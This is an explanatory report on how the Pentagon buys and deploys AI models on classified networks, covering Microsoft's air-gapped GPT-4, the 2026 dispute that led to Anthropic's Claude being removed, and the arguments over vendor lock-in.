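On May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on its air-gapped cloud for top-secret work. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, said it was the first time a major language model had run fully separated from the internet. The service ran on a network that only the US government could reach, and about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

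Microsoft kept the model from learning from its users by making it static. A language model stores what it learns in training as numerical weights. It can read files and answer questions without changing those weights, and on this system they stayed fixed. Otherwise, Chappell said, the model might learn from one person's questions and "somehow reveal that information." Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) attributed this restriction to the air gap, but the air gap is a separate protection that keeps outsiders away from the system. The fixed weights prevent the model from learning one user's secrets and revealing them to another.

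Agencies could still fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, and "build unique workflows on top of that," Chappell told DefenseScoop (*Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024). Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) states that the company would fine-tune a customer's model only if the customer chose this, and would use the customer's own training data. An agency that fine-tunes a model has more to redo if it later switches models.

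Nobody could use the model for real work at the time of the announcement. It had gone live for testing five days earlier, and the intelligence agencies still had to accredit it. Chappell declined to predict when they would. Approval came in January 2025, about eight months after the announcement, and by then the service offered a newer model, GPT-4o, as DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reported. DISA approved the service for secret military work in February, according to Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

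The contract behind the GPT-4 deployment is not public. JWCC covers top-secret services from Microsoft, but the intelligence agencies also buy cloud services separately, and Microsoft may have built the system at its own expense in the hope of later orders. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any other vendor had a chance to compete for the work.

### The cloud provider as gatekeeper

An office on an air-gapped network can use only the AI models already available there, while one on the open internet can sign up for another model the same day. To reach users on air-gapped networks, a developer needs a cloud provider with approved data centers and suitable chips, which few companies have. The provider must then get the AI service itself approved. The government can reject a model or ask for a particular one, but the cloud provider decides which developers to do business with and which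 models to prepare first.

As a major investor in OpenAI, Microsoft had an obvious reason to begin with GPT-4. The three other companies on JWCC did not widen the choice of models for someone working on Microsoft's top-secret cloud in 2024. That choice grew in January 2025, when Microsoft also won approval for a service on which customers could run open-source models or build their own.

The approvals for unclassified work suggest how long a company's models can be approved on one cloud but not another. DISA authorized OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud at levels 4 and 5 in September 2024. OpenAI models on Amazon's cloud reached the same levels in June 2026, 21 months later, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had announced a deal to sell to US agencies through Amazon's cloud only three months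 before that approval. This suggests that business arrangements accounted for more of the delay than security checks did, although Amazon may have started on the approval before the deal was public.

A cloud provider can also offer models from many developers. AWS lists models from Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI on its unclassified government cloud, alongside Amazon's own.

Rivals have also reached top-secret networks. Google's air-gapped cloud won top-secret authorization in April 2024, a month before Microsoft's GPT-4 announcement, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Google later obtained clearance to run its Gemini models there on secret and top-secret work, according to Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini*.

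Clearance did not settle the terms of use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*, the two were still negotiating in 2026 over putting Gemini into classified settings, including extra chips and Google's proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude had by then reached classified systems through Amazon and the software company Palantir. Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its secret and top-secret clouds in January 2026, according to its *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*.

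By early 2026, several leading developers had a way to offer their models on classified networks, but largely through different clouds: OpenAI through Microsoft, Google through its own, and Anthropic through Amazon. An office that wanted another developer's model might have to move to a second cloud or connect its data to one, which would involve much of the rebuilding and re-approval that NAVSEA had wanted to avoid. OpenAI's deal with Amazon also covers classified work, so offices may eventually get OpenAI's models through either Microsoft or Amazon.

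## A forced change of AI supplier in 2026, and the arguments about lock-in

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. OpenAI's models already had approval for secret and top-secret work on Microsoft's cloud, so this probably means Claude was the only model built into the systems military staff actually used. In March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within six months. The order came out of a dispute over terms of use, but it also tested how hard it is to replace an AI supplier.

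### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon through partners such as Palantir. In fall 2025 it discussed with the Pentagon adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's planned AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses," according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

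The Pentagon argued that the law and the military's own leaders should decide how it uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also said that Anthropic's two bans left too many gray areas to be workable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. In a March memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation.

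Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove the products from all systems and networks.

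### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the first law, which Congress passed to protect military systems from sabotage. She ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once it is running on Pentagon systems. So even if the Pentagon were locked in to Claude, Anthropic could refuse to supply new versions or renew a contract, but it could not switch off a model already installed.

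Lin's ruling did not end the exclusion. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that Michael said a week later that Anthropic was still designated. On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

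On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back, since, as Lin noted, nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier.

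The exclusion has been narrower in practice than Trump's original ban. After split rulings in the spring, MeriTalk reported that other agencies could keep working with Anthropic and that defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

### What the switch took

Replacing the model itself was apparently easier than the rest of the change. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the job at minutes and quoted a source close to Palantir who said that it was "simple to swap out the models." Palantir had an interest in making its platform look flexible, but the claim is plausible. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarized information, and had no connection to weapons.

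The work surrounding the model was slower. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. People also had to learn a new model's mistakes, and those with the most customized workflows had the most to relearn. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for the errors Claude tended to make and miss the ones its replacement made.

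An office would have gone through much of the approval testing at the next upgrade even if it had stayed with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model before approving it, because a new version replaces the old one completely.

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, nine days after the deadline, Michael said that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael added that the work on Palantir's software, including the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform,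 had moved months earlier.

It isn't clear what the 90% measures. It could be systems, users or amount of use, and the last tenth may have been the hardest to remove. The figure also dates back to at least August 26, when BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report, said that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products.

Michael's end-of-September date was a forecast, so it doesn't establish that the Pentagon finished on time. There is also no strong evidence that it finished late. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote on October 26 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the Pentagon was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the two reports they cite for the struggle date from March, when the removal had barely begun.

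Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was describing the results of a policy he had helped carry out, and he gave no test scores or costs. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude if users were judging new ChatGPT models against a Claude model that nobody had been allowed to upgrade since March.

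The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the removal order. In June parts of the agency lost access to the model's successor, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's use of Anthropic's models after the order is some evidence that the Pentagon did not think other companies' models could fully replace them for every task, however well those models performed on Maven.

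Even with these uncertainties, the move was much faster than the Navy's estimate of at least 36 months for taking a single system off Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. The comparison is rough, because the Navy's estimate came from officials who wanted to stay, while the progress report came from an official who wanted to leave. The speed of the move also doesn't show that it was cheap, because the offices had no choice about making it. A later switch may take more work, because agents that carry out long tasks inside many other programs are harder to replace than a chatbot that summarizes documents.

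### Seven agreements and three chatbots

The Pentagon had several AI suppliers under contract before the dispute began. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI received contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Seven months later, only Anthropic's Claude was in the military's classified systems, and the other three contracts had not produced a replacement that staff could switch to right away. A senior administration official told Axios that rival models "are just behind" for specialized government work.

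OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Smaller defense AI companies started getting calls from generals and investors, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. The announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* covered seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Some accounts give the number as eight. The Pentagon said it would build "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock." But the seven are not interchangeable, since Amazon and Microsoft mainly provide clouds that run other developers' models, and Nvidia is best known for chips. An agreement also only permits a company's AI on the network,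 and offices still need a version that is installed, approved and good enough for their work.

The Pentagon took almost nine months to add a second developer's models to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. It launched the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute ended the plan for Claude. By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used the platform, all of them with Google's models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026.

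Staff who only ask questions can easily switch between the three chatbots, but switching is harder for those who have built tools on one of them. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT lets staff make custom assistants for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms, and an office that relies on these would probably have to rebuild and retest them on Gemini or Grok.

### Using several models

Michael drew the most direct lesson from the episode, saying in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. His "number one idea" was to get several models, since he said the leading one changes every month or even every week. He based this argument on the pace of AI development. The comparison with JEDI is not his, but it is a natural one because Pentagon leaders had also worried about lock-in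 when they planned that contract.

The events of 2026 support him, with a qualification. Four contracts did not protect the Pentagon in February because only one supplier's model was in place on the networks that mattered. JWCC had the same weakness for Navy systems already built around one vendor's cloud. A second model helps in an emergency only if an office has already connected it, had it approved and tested it on the office's own tasks.

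All this takes money and staff time for every additional model, and staff have to learn each model's quirks. The Pentagon has also excluded one of the leading developers, so if the best model changes as often as Michael says, the Pentagon will sometimes be unable to use it.

### Rebuilding the government's own capacity

Toh and Mullins think adding suppliers doesn't address the deeper problem, which is that over decades the government outsourced technology development and lost the ability to build and maintain systems itself. They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems that feed the models. They would still buy commercial technology, and they accept that rebuilding would be inefficient and expensive at first. They cite the Navy system stuck on Microsoft's cloud as an example of dependence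 on a single vendor. Again, they don't make the comparison to JEDI themselves.

Maven is their best evidence. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. So when the Pentagon replaced Claude on Maven, it changed the model but still depended on Palantir, which runs the platform and holds much of the data. Replacing Palantir would probably be far harder than replacing the model.

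JEDI's history also partly supports this position, since a Pentagon with more cloud experts would have had less reason to want a single vendor. Government expertise would help the Pentagon test replacement models and write software that doesn't depend on any single one. But the Pentagon would still depend on outside models unless the government also trained competitive models of its own, which Toh and Mullins don't propose. They don't estimate how much building this expertise would cost or how long it would take, and the Pentagon would need to keep skilled engineers whom AI companies also want to hire.

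### Accepting one deeply integrated vendor

The Pentagon's 2018 case for a single cloud could be extended to AI, though neither Michael nor Hegseth has made that argument. The argument would be that using one model means one security review, one set of connections to protect and one set of errors for staff to learn. The Pentagon's few experts could focus on using that model well instead of comparing five.

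Claude's history is a fair test of the idea. Anthropic was the first AI company to get its model onto the Pentagon's classified networks, and officials praised it highly. The military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon got a capable tool quickly, without waiting for other companies to catch up.

The 2018 worry about insecure connections between clouds applies less well to AI models, because two models can run inside the same secure cloud and read the same data. The argument about training staff still applies, and may be stronger for AI, because people have to learn by experience where each model goes wrong. That is a reason for an office to use one main model, but a much weaker reason for the whole Pentagon to have no alternative ready.

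### Judging dependence by who sets the terms

Both sides in the Anthropic dispute cared more about control over use than about price. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Michael later said that the military's rules could not be left to one private company. Neither man based his argument on JEDI, which is an imperfect precedent because the fight over it was about who would get the money.

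JEDI helps explain why Anthropic could refuse. JEDI's planners required a vendor that earned most of its revenue from other customers, and such a vendor can afford to lose the Pentagon's business. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $200 million, or about $100 million a year, while Axios put the company's annual revenue at $14 billion. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue, which may be why Hegseth turned to legal threats.

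Having several suppliers helps a buyer avoid suppliers' restrictions only if the suppliers disagree about the terms. Hegseth could threaten to leave one supplier because he believed the others would accept his terms. But OpenAI, which initially agreed to the Pentagon's demand, added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public, and Google proposed its own limits during negotiations. If every leading developer insisted on the same restriction, the Pentagon would face it however many contracts it signed. People who favor such restrictions have the opposite worry, that adding suppliers may not add any limits on the military, because the May agreements allow "lawful operational use."

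The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens the buyer's position. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, even without a hostile motive. CCIA warns that openly stated license terms could now get a company blacklisted. As a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, it has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. A company that fears blacklisting might decide not to sell to the Pentagon, leaving it fewer suppliers to choose from. The seven companies that signed in May did so after Anthropic's designation but before the appeals court upheld it.

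### Purchasing rules and a bill in Congress

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued M-25-22, a memo on how federal agencies should buy AI. The office told agencies to guard against lock-in with contract terms on matters such as the portability of data and models, but it exempted AI bought for national security systems, which include classified military networks. The memo therefore did not cover the systems where the Pentagon depended on Claude, though it could apply to some of the Pentagon's ordinary office software.

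Hegseth's January 2026 instruction applies to those networks, but it addresses a different kind of dependence. An "any lawful use" clause stops a supplier from limiting what the military does with a model, but it doesn't make the model easier to replace.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024. It would have required the Pentagon to hold competitions when buying cloud services and AI models from large providers, and to protect the government's rights over its own data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Any version introduced in the current Congress will also lapse unless it becomes law before the session ends in early January 2027.
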